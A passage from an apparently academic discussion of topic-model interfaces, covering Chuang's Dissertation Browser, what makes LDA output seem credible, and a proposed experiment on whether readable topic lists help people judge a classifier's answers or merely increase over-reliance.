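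Chuang and colleagues use this experience to separate two properties of a display, interpretation and trust. They define interpretation as how easily an analyst can draw conclusions about the data from the model, and trust as the actual and perceived accuracy of those conclusions. The departmental map was easy to interpret, but the conclusion it suggested was false. Trust is more commonly defined as the user's belief alone, whether or not that belief is accurate.

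The team also used the browser to find a fault in the topics. They had tried three measures of similarity between departments. One compared distinctive words, another compared LDA topics, and the third estimated how often theses in one department borrow the vocabulary of another. All three produced a plausible map, but the maps disagreed. When the team used the LDA measure to look at the English department alone, they saw that it had placed the humanities much too close together. The word-borrowing measure agreed best with experts, so they adopted it.

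The team could find these faults because people at a university know roughly which departments have related interests, and they could open individual theses to check a surprising link. Users who are shown an explanation of a prediction often have no such evidence. The account also comes from the display's own designers and has no comparison group, so it shows that a display can expose a fault but not how often users would notice one.

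Chuang later checked a topic model of research on information visualisation against experts' lists of the main areas of their field. At least three experts agreed on each of 28 areas. Of the best LDA model's 50 topics, 22 were junk and four covered the single area of graphs and networks. Perception and animation were missing. A user who saw only the model's topics could have spotted the junk, but would have had no reason to notice that animation was absent.

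### What makes a topic model seem credible?

The thesis *Facilitating assessment of topic modelling credibility* examines what makes people believe LDA's output, using experiments and interviews with displays that varied in design and in how much of the algorithm's working they showed. Showing more of the working generally increased trust, as did a well-designed interface, but too much complexity made LDA seem less credible.

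This advice is useful to a designer whose users reject a good topic model. It doesn't help much with calibration, because a clear interface could make a poor topic model more credible too. The Dissertation Browser's map of departments, for example, was attractive and readable but invited a false conclusion. To find out whether transparency helps people trust the right models, an experimenter would have to vary the quality of the topics as well as the display.

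### Why naming scores don't measure reliance

None of these studies showed people a classifier's answer, explained it with topic clusters and recorded whether they followed the answer when it was right and when it was wrong. The fake-news assistant study could have tested this if the clusters described in DARPA's overview had been built.

Good scores for naming or coherence are not evidence that topic word lists help users judge a model, because the scores depend only on the topics. Suppose users correctly name 19 of the 20 topics in a panel about hotel reviews. If the developer kept the panel but replaced the classifier with a coin flip, users would still name 19 topics correctly, even though they should no longer follow the system's answers.

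The problem remains even when a classifier does use the topics. One might learn to associate mentions of husbands, visits and Chicago with fake reviews. It would correctly reject many invented stories about romantic weekends, but it might also reject a genuine review by someone who spent an anniversary in Chicago. The panel would show the same topic in both cases, and users could name it perfectly. To know when to doubt the answer, they would need other evidence, such as how often reviews with this topic turn out to be genuine.

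Readable topics might increase over-reliance on a model. In Lai and Tan's experiment, highlighting random words made people follow a classifier more often, and Miller and Alexander found that people readily see coherence in the words of random clusters. Showing a readable topic list beside a prediction could make the prediction seem better founded than it is, though neither team tested this.

To test directly whether topics help people judge a classifier, an experimenter could ask them for a decision before and after showing them its answer, as some of the heat map experiments did. One group would see the answer with the topics the classifier used, another with random clusters, and a third would see only the answer. The experimenter would count separately how often people switched to right answers and to wrong ones. If both kinds of switch were as common with random clusters as with the real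 topics, people would have gained nothing from what the topics meant, however well they could name them.
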